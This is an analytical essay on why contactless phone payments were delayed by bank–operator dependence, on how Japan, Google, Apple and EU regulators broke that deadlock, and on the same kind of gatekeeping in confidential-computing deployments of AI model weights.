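The Dutch partners had been watching a British case. In June 2011, Vodafone, Telefónica (which owned O2) and Everything Everywhere (which ran Orange and T-Mobile in the UK) announced a joint venture called Project Oscar. It would offer one platform for payment cards, tickets and coupons. Banks, retailers and others would rent space on the SIM by subscription, according to Finextra's *EC green lights UK telcos' mobile wallet plans*.

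The European Commission had to decide whether the operators could use their SIMs to keep out competitors such as Google and PayPal. This is nearly the same question as whether a bank had to depend on the operators. The operators notified the Commission of the venture in March 2012. The Commission began an in-depth investigation in April and cleared the venture without conditions on 4 September.

The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 4 września 2012 r* (2013), a Polish version of its decision summary, accepts much of the case against the operators. Access to a secure element appeared essential, and in 2012 the element was most likely to be in the SIM or a chip built into the phone. The operators were technically able to shut competitors out of the SIMs they supplied. But most of the companies that answered the Commission's questions thought the operators could not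 stop competitors from offering a payment service some other way. The Commission also expected new products, including memory cards, NFC stickers and cloud storage, to put pressure on the venture. It cleared the venture because it judged that competitors had, or would soon have, other ways to reach customers.

The Commission reached a similar view the next year about a Belgian joint venture between the operator Belgacom and the bank BNP Paribas Fortis. EuropaWire's *The European Commission cleared Belgacom and BNP Paribas Fortis joint venture m-commerce* (2013) reports that the Commission found Belgacom could not harm competing services by refusing them access to its SIMs, because a secure element did not have to be on a SIM. The Commission also found that the bank could not harm them by withholding its payment cards, because customers could get cards elsewhere.

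These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the dependence argument, in which nobody could launch a phone payment without the operator's SIM. They don't show that the alternatives worked in practice. The Commission had to predict whether a venture would damage competition, and a rival product that was still a year or two away could count in the venture's favour. A product released in 2013 would have been too late for a bank that wanted to launch in 2009. Verizon's treatment of Google also shows that an operator could obstruct the use of a chip built into the phone, though US operators may have had more influence over handsets than operators in Belgium or the UK had.

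The British case also shows that trying to solve the problem by joint venture can cause delay. Clearance came more than a year after the announcement. The operators could start hiring staff and set up the company, later named Weve, only after clearance, as Vodafone UK (2012) said in a statement with its partners. They expected to launch mobile marketing first and payments later.

### Fees and approvals

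Several gatekeepers might do damage even when each behaves sensibly, and simple arithmetic can show how much. In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed a version of this problem in which a brass maker has to buy both copper and zinc.

Suppose the share of people who use a phone payment service is 1 minus its total price. The service has *n* gatekeepers with no costs, and each sets its own fee independently. If the others charge *F* in total, a gatekeeper that charges *f* earns *f* × (1 − *F* − *f*). It earns the most when *f* is (1 − *F*)/2. When all of them do this, each charges 1/(*n* + 1), and sales also come to 1/(*n* + 1).

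| Gatekeepers | Fee each charges | Total price | Sales | Combined income of gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |

With three gatekeepers instead of one, each fee is lower but the total price is higher, and sales fall by half. The gatekeepers also earn less. Each would earn more if they all lowered their fees, but a gatekeeper that does so alone loses income while the others share the benefit of the extra sales.

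For a customer who wanted to put an existing card on a phone, only the operator and the bank were gatekeepers, because the intermediary was replaceable. In this model, that means sales of 1/3 instead of 1/2. A customer has one operator, so three operators in a country do not add three fees to one card. Operators become gatekeepers to each other's business only if a bank or shop considers the service worthless without national coverage and so needs all of them.

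The result also changes if customers can bypass the gatekeepers. If customers can get an equally good service elsewhere for 0.3, the gatekeepers will lose every sale if they charge more than 0.3 in total, and 0.7 of the customers buy from somebody, however many gatekeepers there are. The Commission expected alternatives to the SIM to have this effect.

The model assumes that firms set fees separately, without bargaining over a joint price, and that demand falls linearly as the price rises. It also assumes that the service exists. Fees may explain why few banks wanted space on a SIM, but in the model some sales remain even with five gatekeepers. Most of the countries that Ozcan and Santos studied had no commercial service by 2009, and the chance of getting everybody to agree is more relevant to that than the price.

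Suppose a launch needs approval from five firms, and each has an 80% chance of approving. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five approve is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the launch will probably fail even though each firm will probably approve it. The 80% is hypothetical, since nobody has measured how often banks or operators approved such projects.

Firms can also reconsider. If those that approve stay committed and the rest decide again each year, the chance that all five have approved is about 82% after two years and 96% after three, so the delay would be fairly short. But if any refusal leads the other firms to withdraw their approval, all five have to start again, and the chance of agreement stays at 33% each year. The average wait is then about three years, and there is a 14% chance that the firms still have no agreement after five years. Handset makers and shops that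 would not invest until everybody else had committed were closer to this second case.

Independence is a doubtful assumption too. If all five firms base their decision on the same sales forecast, they will tend to approve or refuse together, and the chance of a launch may be as high as 80%. If a design that pleases one firm puts off another, the chance may be far below 33%, or even zero. Banks and operators had roughly this second problem when they argued about the SIM, because each wanted the arrangement that gave it the customer.

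### Terminals, phones, customers and standards

At least four other factors could explain the delay. Few shops had contactless terminals, few people had NFC phones, customers were satisfied with their cards, and the industry took a long time to agree on standards. Some of these resulted partly from the dispute between banks and operators, so counting them as entirely separate causes would understate the dispute's effect.

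Terminals were scarce, and T-Mobile gave this as a reason for leaving the Dutch consortium. But contactless plastic cards needed the same terminals and did not need an operator. Ozcan and Santos report more than 80 million contactless cards and 500,000 card readers at over 40,000 merchants in 2009, apparently in the US. Many American shops therefore had readers when hardly any customers had a phone that could use them. The shortage of terminals alone cannot explain why phone payments were so far behind contactless cards. In much of Europe, where contactless cards arrived later, the shortage probably mattered more.

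However, plastic cards had an advantage unrelated to business partners. A bank could post a contactless card to a customer who had never asked for one, and the customer could keep paying the old way. Paying by phone required a suitable phone and SIM, and some effort to set up. The number of cards issued is therefore weak evidence of how many customers wanted to pay by tapping.

The shortage of phones is harder to separate from the dispute. Handset makers told Ozcan and Santos that they were waiting for banks and operators. In *The NFC Tragicomedy*, Nordlund (2014) puts more of the blame on the operators, who were slow to adopt the connection between the SIM and the radio because they could not see how they would make money from NFC. An operator with such doubts might have hesitated to order expensive phones even if every bank had accepted its terms.

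Evidence on demand is poor on both sides. Ozcan and Santos rely on trials in which users were satisfied. Nordlund writes that by 2012 there was "no demand", but gives no figures, and the next sentence is about banks that did not want to hand payments over to operators. Nordlund ran Mobey Forum, which banks lead, and had worked at Nokia for ten years, so the article may be harder on operators than a neutral account would be. The Commission was more cautious, expecting people to keep using ordinary and contactless cards alongside phones, and thought those cards would compete with phone payments to some degree. If paying by card already takes only a few seconds, paying by phone cannot save the customer much time.

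Slow standards may be the easiest of the four to connect with operator control. Nokia released a phone with a built-in secure element in 2004. According to Nordlund, operators objected almost immediately because they saw no need for a second smart card and feared handset makers might use it to bypass the SIM. Nordlund estimates that the operators' push for the SIM, which meant waiting for the single wire protocol, delayed the industry by at least three years. ETSI approved the protocol in October 2007, so the estimate is plausible, though firms would probably have spent part of that time testing and improving any design.

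Operators caused further delay because each implemented the technology in its own way. Nordlund describes the result for banks as "long, complex, costly and heinously frustrating". A bank had to deal with these differences even if every operator consented, so dependence caused delays even where nobody refused.

### How much of the delay can dependence explain?

Western banks might have offered phone payments widely between 2004, when NFC was ready, and Apple's US launch in 2014. There is direct evidence that banks and operators hindered each other for roughly the first half of that period. Nordlund attributes at least three years of delay to the operators' insistence on the SIM, and Ozcan and Santos recorded continuing disputes until the end of 2009. Their comparison of countries also supports this, since phone payments launched years earlier in Japan, where an operator and a card company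 belonged to the same corporate group.

Agreement between banks and operators might not have brought phone payments forward by five years. Even if they had settled everything in 2004, handset makers would still have had to build the phones, and shops would have had to install terminals. A clear business model might have led them to do so sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner. If one accepts Nordlund's figure, three years is a reasonable estimate of the delay to the first commercial launches, but any longer estimate is a guess.

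After 2009 the causes are more mixed. The Dutch partners had conflicting aims, worries about competition law and a growing belief that they could manage without each other. Verizon kept Google's payment service off its phones, but that service was still very small. The operators controlled Isis themselves, and it closed within three years of its launch. Dependence is a good explanation for why banks and operators did not offer phone payments together earlier, but a much weaker one for why customers made little use of the services available to them.

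## What finally got phone payments moving?

Phone payments got past the deadlock between banks and operators in four ways. Japan's largest operator bought its way into the card business. In Malaysia and Singapore, an outside body brought the two industries together. Google changed its phone software so that banks could do without a secure element, and therefore without the operators' permission. Apple put its own secure element in the iPhone and dealt with banks directly, so banks needed Apple's permission instead of the operators'. In most Western countries, phone payments spread only after Google and Apple made these changes in 2013 and 2014.

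### An operator that bought into a card company

NTT DoCoMo had more than half of Japan's mobile subscribers, and Japanese operators decided which features went into the phones they sold. In January 2004 DoCoMo and Sony formed a joint venture to adapt Sony's contactless chip for phones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Here Comes The Wallet Phone*. The venture also supplied the chip to two rival operators. The first "wallet phones" went on sale that July. Customers could load money onto the chip by putting cash into a convenience store machine, so they could pay by phone before DoCoMo had a card issuer.

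To offer credit, DoCoMo needed a card company. NTT DoCoMo's *Joint Promotion of New Credit-Payment Service using Mobile-Wallet Handsets* (2005) sets out a plan to buy 34% of Sumitomo Mitsui Card, Japan's second-largest card company, for about 98 billion yen, or nearly $1 billion. iD was a payment brand that DoCoMo created for card issuers to use, as NTT DoCoMo (2005) explained shortly before launching it that December. These announcements contradict Ozcan and Santos, who write that a small credit card company named ID happened to belong to the same corporate group, and who use Japan to show how a group can solve the dependence problem internally.

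Like any other operator, DoCoMo had depended on the card industry. To end that dependence, it then bought about 18% of another card company, UC Card, for about 1 billion yen, according to the seller, Mizuho Bank (2006). In April 2006 NTT DoCoMo (2006) announced that it would start lending to customers itself under the name DCMX.

DoCoMo wanted its first stake to be at least 33.4% because that would give it a veto, according to The Paypers' *NTT DoCoMo to enter Japan's credit card market*. But it was still open to working with other card companies. Its president told Murakami (2005), in *Mobile Phones Becoming e-Wallets*, that DoCoMo wanted to work with others "in a non-exclusive way", since customers would find the phone more useful if more shops accepted it. By September 2010, 67 card companies were offering payments through iD, according to NTT DOCOMO (2010).

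DoCoMo also paid to get terminals into shops. American Banker's *Japanese telco seeks to expand use of mobile credit service* (2008) reports that DoCoMo bought 2% of the convenience-store chain Lawson and agreed to pay 9 billion yen for 3% of another chain, FamilyMart. An analyst said the chains used the money to subsidise their terminals. A 300 million yen venture with McDonald's was to put terminals in nearly 4,000 restaurants.

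Without the Lawson shares, these deals come to about 108 billion yen. DoCoMo earned roughly 1.5% on payments made through its own credit service. The Nomura Research Institute expected Japanese consumers to spend 1.4 trillion yen in 2008 using contactless payments of every kind, mostly prepaid cards from other companies. If DoCoMo had earned 1.5% on all of that spending, it would have made 21 billion yen that year and needed about five years to match what it had spent on the deals. DoCoMo kept the shares, so the 108 billion yen was an investment rather than a simple cost, but few operators could have afforded it.

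### How many people in Japan paid by phone?

Ozcan and Santos report that by September 2009, 60% of DoCoMo's customers were using the service at 420,000 points of sale. Both figures are less impressive than they look, and they seem to come from NTT DOCOMO's *Subscriptions to DOCOMO's Credit Payment Service Top 10 million* (2009).

The 420,000 are card readers, and a shop can have several. At the end of 2007, DoCoMo's partners had installed 240,000 iD terminals at a little over 100,000 locations, not counting vending machines. At the same ratio, 420,000 readers would be spread across roughly 200,000 locations.

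The 60% figure is harder to believe. DoCoMo wrote that about 60% of its customers were "using" wallet phone services, but a year later it gave almost the same share for customers who just had a phone with the chip. It had also told American Banker that only about 30% of customers with wallet phones used any wallet service, including train tickets, loyalty cards and airline check-in, at least once a month. If that was still true in 2009, about 18% of all DoCoMo's customers used their wallet phone in a given month, and fewer used it to pay.

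Other early evidence also suggests low use. In a December 2006 survey of 500 DoCoMo subscribers, only about 4.5% had ever used iD credit on their phones. By early 2008 about 5 million people had registered for iD, but a source told American Banker that 90% of them had a limited version with a monthly cap of 10,000 yen. Anyone aged 12 or over could sign up for this version with a few clicks, and purchases went on the phone bill. Nomura estimated that about a fifth of the 43 million people who used contactless electronic money in 2007 did so by phone. That is fewer than 9 million people, although operators had distributed more than 40 million wallet phones.

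Ease of setup also mattered. DoCoMo loaded its payment program onto phones before selling them. The railway company JR East required up to three downloads for its phone ticket and at first accepted only customers who had JR East's own credit card. It signed up about 800,000 people in two years, fewer than it had hoped.

Japan is therefore good evidence that dependence among partners can delay a launch. Once a single company could commit money to the phones, the card business and the shops, customers could pay by phone years before most Europeans could. But removing the dependence did not make people want to pay that way. Many Japanese customers whose phones had the chip still paid in cash at shops that had a terminal.

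### Buying a bank elsewhere

Operators in other countries also tried to bring payments in-house. Mobilkom Austria already owned a bank, so it is a better example than DoCoMo of a company with both phone service and payments. In 2009 it announced a credit card with Visa and planned to put the card on phones in 2010.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest operator, bought 49% of the card issuer Hana Card in late 2009. In 2010 China Mobile bought 20% of Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. Ozcan and Santos present the Korean purchase as the way to a large-scale launch, but both operators were still preparing their services when the study ended.

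An operator that owns a stake in one bank still depends on all the others. China Mobile could expect cooperation from the bank it partly owned, but most of its subscribers presumably banked elsewhere. DoCoMo reduced this problem by letting other card companies use iD. People in China later paid by phone in huge numbers, mostly by scanning QR codes with Alipay and WeChat apps, which needed neither an operator's chip nor an NFC terminal.

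DoCoMo has continued to buy financial companies. In May 2025 it announced a plan to acquire nearly two-thirds of an online bank for about 420 billion yen, according to The Nation's *NTT Docomo to acquire SBI Sumishin Net Bank* (2025).

### Bringing the parties together

In Malaysia, Visa acted as a broker, getting companies to agree one at a time. In 2008 it arranged for Maybank, a large Malaysian bank, to put its Visa accounts on phones. Maxis, the country's largest operator, joined after seeing that Maybank and Visa had already agreed. The service opened in 2009, and Ozcan and Santos count it as the second official launch of NFC phone payments, after Japan's.

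The order probably helped, because Maxis did not have to worry that the bank might pull out after Maxis had committed itself. But Visa kept the group small, and a customer needed a Maybank Visa account, a Maxis subscription and one particular Nokia phone. Extending the service to other banks and operators would have meant more negotiations.

Singapore's government tried to involve the whole market. In January 2008 its Infocomm Development Authority invited banks, operators and transport companies to plan a national system, and they negotiated for a year. The authority offered to be a single point of contact that all of them could trust. It also wanted Visa's and MasterCard's contactless systems to work together. From November 2009 to May 2010, it offered shops that joined lower transaction fees and no set-up or monthly rental charges. Those terms addressed the shortage of terminals, which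 an agreement between banks and operators would not have solved. But by then the planning had taken almost two years, and shops were only starting to sign up.

Payter, the Dutch start-up, had offered to do similar work. It was connecting the systems of large retail chains, installing readers and writing software so that banks and operators could join an existing system. When it closed in 2009, it blamed "an inability to gain sufficient scale" with the support it had.

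Payter was at least as neutral as Visa, which wanted people to use Visa cards, but it had little to offer a company that preferred to wait. Visa had a card network that Maybank already used, and Singapore's government could offer shops better terms. Three cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that banks and operators needed more from a broker than impartiality.

### Doing without the chip

When a customer taps a phone that has a secure element, the NFC radio passes the terminal's messages to that chip. With host card emulation, the radio passes them to the phone's operating system, which hands them to an ordinary app. The app answers as a plastic card would, so the shop can keep its terminal.

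BlackBerry had built something similar to host card emulation into one of its phones before the US start-up SimplyTapp coined the term in 2012. Google added the feature to Android 4.4 in late 2013, when about 80% of smartphones ran Android. A bank could now put a card on an Android phone without renting space on a SIM or hiring a trusted service manager.

Banks still needed the card networks to accept payments made this way. Visa and MasterCard announced their support in February 2014, and Royal Bank of Canada launched a service that December. Those ten months were not much shorter than the year or more a bank needed to launch on a SIM. The bank no longer needed the operator, but it still had to build and test a payment service.

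The card networks had good reason to hesitate. Anyone who takes control of a phone's operating system may be able to read an app's memory, including any keys in it. Banks and card networks dealt with this by giving the phone less to steal:

1. The card network replaces the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number that works only in certain circumstances, such as contactless payments from that phone.
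2. The bank or the network keeps the long-term key on its own servers and sends the phone a few temporary keys, each good for a limited time or number of purchases.
3. When the customer taps, the app uses a temporary key to compute a code for that purchase and sends the code and the token to the terminal.
4. The network matches the token to the real card, checks the code and asks the bank to approve the payment.
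5. When the phone runs short of keys, it goes online to collect more.

Suppose a phone holds ten single-use keys, each good for a purchase of up to €50. A thief who copies them can spend at most €500. If the phone held a permanent key instead and the thief made five €50 purchases a day, the loss would reach €7,500 in a month unless the bank noticed. An attack that costs €1,000 per phone would be worthwhile against the permanent key but not against the single-use keys. These numbers are invented, but the bank can choose how many keys to send and how long they last.

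The calculation is less reassuring if one piece of malware can attack many phones. Stealing €500 from each of 10,000 phones would bring in €5 million, at very little cost per phone. The bank therefore also has to detect and refuse unusual payments.

Tokens do not require host card emulation. The device-specific account number that Apple keeps in its secure element is also a token.

### Apple takes the operators' place

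Apple launched its payment service in the US in October 2014, using a secure element built into the iPhone. Apple also controlled the NFC radio, the operating system and the screen where customers saw their cards, which was much the same position the operators had wanted.

Banks had objected to paying operators and to having little say over how their cards appeared on the phone, but they accepted both from Apple. One reason was probably that Apple's coverage had far fewer gaps. A bank needed a contract with each operator, but a single contract with Apple covered customers with a suitable iPhone on any network. Those customers also kept their cards when they changed operator.

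Apple's charges were also easier for banks to accept. US banks reportedly paid Apple 0.15% of each credit card purchase, whereas Isis, the operators' joint service, had asked for about $5 a year per customer. A customer would have to spend more than $3,300 a year by phone before Apple cost the bank more than Isis. Because demand was so uncertain, a fee based on spending was less risky for banks, which paid Apple nothing if a customer added a card and never used it.

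The US operators could not keep Apple's payment service off the iPhone the way Verizon had kept Google's payment app off one of its phones. In early 2015, the operators agreed to preinstall Google's app on Android phones.

It is hard to separate Apple's effect from other changes at about the same time. From October 2015, the US card networks made shops liable for some kinds of fraud if they did not have terminals for chip cards. Many shops bought new terminals, many of which also accepted contactless payments. Host card emulation and tokens had arrived within the previous two years. Many people in Japan had wallet phones but used them little, so Apple's bargaining power would probably have achieved much less without the new terminals. Apple and Google ended the need for the operators' consent while other obstacles were also getting smaller.

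### What the EU opened on the iPhone

Apple did not let other companies' apps use the iPhone's NFC radio to pay in shops. A bank that rejected Apple's terms could offer contactless payments on Android but not on the iPhone.

The EU took four years to change this. The European Commission opened a competition investigation in June 2020, set out its preliminary view in May 2022 that Apple was abusing a dominant position, and made Apple's promises legally binding in July 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Apple opening access to 'tap and go' technology* (2024), Apple must let other payment apps in the European Economic Area use the radio free of charge for ten years. Customers can choose one as their default, open it by double-clicking the side button and approve a payment with their face or fingerprint. An independent process reviews Apple's decisions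 to refuse access. If Apple breaks its promises, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

But these apps have to use host card emulation, because Apple keeps the secure element for itself. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said host card emulation was already common and would be simpler for companies with an Android app, according to heise's *Competition for Apple Pay*. The Commission had used similar reasoning in 2012, when it cleared the British operators' joint venture partly because it expected competitors to find alternatives to the SIM. The reasoning was stronger in 2024 because banks were already using host card emulation.

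The European Central Bank (ECB) was less satisfied. Cipollone (2024), in *Feedback on commitments offered by Apple over access restrictions*, complained on its behalf that payments would be slower than Apple's own and that customers could make fewer of them while the phone was offline. The commitments also left out watches, online shopping and payments between people. Cipollone's main concern was the digital euro, an electronic form of cash that the ECB wants to issue. Vestager said in July that the ECB had accepted the arrangement, and the Commission left open any later rules on the digital euro.

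### Offline money needs the chip

The ECB wants the digital euro to work without an internet connection. GeekRadar's *The digital euro’s offline test comes down to the second payment* (2026) describes the ECB's planned test, in which one person pays another five euros by bringing their phones together, and the second person spends the same five euros with a third before any of the phones goes back online.

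Host card emulation is poorly suited to offline payments. Suppose Anna pays Ben five euros while both phones are offline. If Ben can copy his phone's memory, he can pay Carla, restore the copy and pay somebody else with the same money. No bank is there to refuse the second payment. Temporary keys don't help, because Ben hasn't stolen anything and his keys are valid. The phone itself has to stop its owner from spending the money twice, so it needs a component that the owner cannot alter. Cipollone writes that secure elements are currently the technology that offers this.

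The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest digital platforms, covers only companies and services that the Commission has designated, so it cannot make every phone maker open its secure elements. Article 33 of the proposed digital euro law would go further, requiring phone makers and providers of electronic communication services, which include mobile operators, to open the secure elements in their devices on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

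Payment companies would still have to agree terms with the firms that control the chips, and Cipollone expects those talks will need speeding up. Cipollone also asks for a guarantee of enough free storage on the chip for the offline money. Banks had faced both problems with the SIM.

EU lawmakers advanced the digital euro in late 2025 and 2026 but left payment providers' access to mobile devices unsettled. The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 19 December 2025, according to Bundesbank's *The digital euro* (2026). That position includes fair access to mobile devices for payment providers, according to Financial IT's *Digital Euro*. The project won key backing in the European Parliament in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026).

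In November, the think tank CEPS was still discussing Article 33 as a proposal in *To get the digital euro's governance right* (2026), and at the end of that month euro-area leaders were still pressing for the digital euro law to be finished. The ECB aims to be ready to issue the first digital euros in 2029, but only if the EU adopts the law in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB enters next phase of digital euro development* (2026).

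A 2024 EU regulation already requires member states to offer people an identity wallet, a phone app for proving who they are, by the end of 2026. Platforms designated under the Digital Markets Act must give wallet providers free access to the phone features they need. A government can also launch a wallet without using the phone's chip, by keeping the wallet's keys in secure hardware in a data centre, but an offline payment can't rely on a data centre in the same way.

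Apple has started charging developers outside the EU for access to its secure element. In August 2024 it announced that developers in seven countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, would be able to use the chip if they signed a commercial agreement and paid fees. Mobile operators had once offered banks much the same deal for space on the SIM.

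## Who can say no when model weights run in an enclave?

Unlike a bank that wanted its card on an operator's SIM, a model owner that runs its weights on somebody else's machines can usually keep the most important key, the one that decrypts the weights. But it still depends on the host to run the machines and on the chip makers to vouch for them.

### Three parties and the host's promises

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a design for running a model without letting anyone copy it. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, is a security company.

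The design has three parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the customer wants to keep its questions and the model's answers secret. The host wants to sell computing while assuring the other two that it can't see the weights, the questions or the answers. Each party plans as if the other two might attack it.

The host makes up to four promises. First, its hardware keeps the enclave's memory and calculations apart from everything else on the machine. Second, the root of trust measures the software correctly and nobody has leaked its signing key. Third, data can be decrypted only inside the enclave. Fourth, and optionally, the host's staff cannot get into the machines or change their settings.

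A host that buys processors from Intel and AI accelerators from Nvidia cannot guarantee the first two promises itself, so it passes on the chip makers' assurances. Amazon is an exception, because it designed Nitro, the system that isolates its enclaves and signs their attestations. The model owner then has one fewer firm to trust, but relies on Amazon both to run the machine and to vouch for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that outsiders may find it hard to check whether a host has locked out its staff. A security consultancy examined Amazon's claim that it has done so.

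### Building the code and starting the enclave

Nvidia's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, describes a similar design for machines that customers run themselves. Its chapter *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* names the party responsible for each step.

Somebody first has to build the program that will run in the enclave, where it fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The program contains no secrets, so anyone may read its code, but it will handle both the weights and the customer's data. If the model owner builds it alone, the customer cannot rule out that it copies the data, and the model owner likewise cannot rule out that a program built by the host copies the weights.

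The finished program may differ from the published source code, so the parties need a way to check it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results are identical. The parties can also use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source code, or accept a program that a third party has built and checked. Any party can cause a delay at this stage, but one program can load many different models, so the parties may not need to agree often.

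In Nvidia's design, the model owner builds and signs the software, encrypts the weights and writes the rules for releasing the decryption key. A customer that distrusts the software can refuse to run it, but won't get the key if it substitutes its own version.

The host then sets up the machine, switches the accelerators to their confidential mode and starts the enclave. The host can refuse, delay or stop the service at any time, sometimes with good reason. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* points out that infrastructure providers cannot be sure their tenants' software is free of malicious code, and an enclave makes that software harder to monitor while it runs.

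### Evidence from two kinds of chip

Once the hardware has measured the enclave, the model owner needs evidence about the accelerators as well as the processor, because the weights will pass through both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include accelerators, the first of which has two versions:

- The accelerator has an enclave of its own. In the simpler version, the weights stay encrypted until they reach it, and the processor only passes them on. In the other version, an enclave on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator.
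- The accelerator has no enclave, and the host attaches it to the one on the processor. The weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, which leaves them open to some attacks.

Where the enclaves are placed affects which chip makers the model owner has to trust. In the simpler version, where only the accelerator has an enclave, only its maker has to vouch for the hardware that sees the weights. If both chips have enclaves, both makers have to vouch for it.

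Nvidia's current accelerators need the processor's enclave as well as their own. Intel explains that the accelerator's enclave relies on the processor's to establish trust and to manage the data passing between them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, likewise find that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the processor's enclave to isolate memory and verify code. If an accelerator could do this by itself, the processor's maker, Intel or AMD, would no longer be among the firms that can stop a deployment.

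### Checking the evidence

The verifier can reject evidence that is out of date, comes from unexpected firmware or software, or shows that somebody has turned off a security feature. Much of what the verifier needs comes from the chip makers, which limits how much it matters who runs it.

Intel sells a checking service called Intel Trust Authority. When a customer asks it to check an Nvidia accelerator, it sends the evidence to Nvidia's service and copies Nvidia's findings into its report. Cohere, which develops language models, describes a set-up that uses Intel's service for the processor and Nvidia's for the accelerator. If either service is down, new enclaves in this set-up cannot pass the check.

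According to Nvidia's *Deployment Guide*, customers can send the evidence to Nvidia to check, check it themselves on the machine, or run their own checking service. Nvidia recommends its own service for most production use. It also plans to require an API key, a password that identifies the customer's software, for every production deployment, which would give Nvidia a simple way to refuse a customer.

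A model owner that runs its own verifier still has to know what measurements to expect from a genuine chip and which certificates the makers have revoked. It could set the verifier to ignore a revocation, but then it would have little reason to trust the chip.

A chip maker can also block a deployment by accident. Nvidia repaired certain Hopper accelerators by permanently turning off faulty memory channels, which changed the measurements the hardware reported. Older drivers did not accept the new measurements, so genuine accelerators failed attestation. A newer driver fixed the problem, but a new driver also changes the measurements. In a deployment like the one Nvidia describes, the host would have to install the driver and the model owner would have to approve the new measurements.

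### Releasing the key and serving customers

If the evidence passes, the key server encrypts the key so that only this enclave can read it, then sends it. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* specifies that the system must "fail closed", withholding the key if anything does not match, so a mismatch leads to an outage rather than a leak.

Suppose starting the model requires the host, Intel's service, Nvidia's service and the key server, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are available together 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, of the time. Starts would fail during about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if only one service were needed. An outage at the verifier or the key server would not affect copies of the model that are already running.

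Withholding the key is a weaker power than switching off the machine, because once the enclave has decrypted the weights, it no longer needs the key server. A refusal therefore takes effect only at the next restart. The model owner could write the program so that it has to renew its permission every day. The owner could then stop a running copy within a day, but a key server failure lasting more than a day would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

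Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline for particularly risky models and connecting it only when an enclave needs the key, so that thieves would have less time to attack it. But a machine that crashed at night might have to wait for somebody to reconnect the server.

A customer can also refuse to send data unless the enclave provides an attestation that it is running the promised software. If the attestation checks out, the customer encrypts its questions so that only that enclave can read them. If one customer refuses, the model owner normally loses only that customer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes a stricter order, in which the enclave receives the model owner's key only after both the owner and the customer have verified the enclave. In a service with a single customer, this would let the customer stop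 the model from loading.

### Every update needs approval again

A change to the firmware, the host's operating system or a driver may mean that the enclave's evidence no longer matches the approved values. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore calls for new values before the key server releases keys to production machines. If the host installs an update before the model owner has approved it, the service may keep running but will fail at its next start. The model owner can therefore delay the host's security updates by being slow to approve them, and may itself have to wait for the host to install a fix that the chip maker has already released.

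If someone finds a security flaw in the enclave program, the model owner has to stop releasing keys to that version. Otherwise an attacker who controls the host can start the old program, wait for it to receive the key, and then exploit the flaw to steal the weights. Nvidia advises keeping the old values so that operators can return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. That is sensible for ordinary faults, but a version with a known security flaw must not get the key, even if the new version doesn't work and the service has to stop.

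### What RAND's highest security levels require

How much a model owner should worry about the host depends on who might want the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateurs, and SL3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers, who can carry out more than 100 a year. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and could plausibly stop most of them.

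RAND interviewed about 30 experts, who largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

At SL4, RAND sets three conditions for enclaves:

1. The enclave has to withstand physical attacks.
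2. The key that encrypts the weights has to be generated inside the enclave and stored nowhere else.
3. The enclave may run only code that someone has audited and signed in advance, and that code may output only the model's answers.

In 2024, no enclave in an accelerator met the first condition. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial designs still excluded physical attacks in 2026.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the second condition effectively requires the key server to run inside the enclave. Their agreement with RAND is not independent support for the idea, because the head of Pattern Labs co-wrote the RAND report.

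A key that never leaves the enclave is harder to steal but easier to lose. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in the memory of a running machine. The host could destroy the key by restarting that machine, and the model owner would then have to load the weights again from another copy. At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup way to recover a key. Better protection against theft by the host can therefore make it easier for the host to interrupt the service.

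SL4 would also rule out many hosts. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4's requirements for storing weights, although a more specialised one might. The model owner's machines would need at least a separate room.

RAND also proposes cables that physically limit how much data can leave in a year, for example to 5% of the size of the weights. For the 400-gigabyte model that Asad and Grunseid tested, this would be 20 gigabytes a year, or about 630 bytes a second. At six bytes per English word, the model could send out about 100 words a second, enough for four users receiving 25 each. A host could hardly run a popular public service with a limit anywhere near 5%. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits were practical.

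RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from leading AI companies, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard, published in March 2026. A NIST workshop that July included talks on the task force's standard and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

The draft proposes keeping the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. It uses "weight enclave" to mean an isolated part of that network in a single building, rather than a protected area of a processor. The main use would be the model owner's own AI research, not answering customers' questions, so the owner would have no outside customer to satisfy and might not need an outside host.

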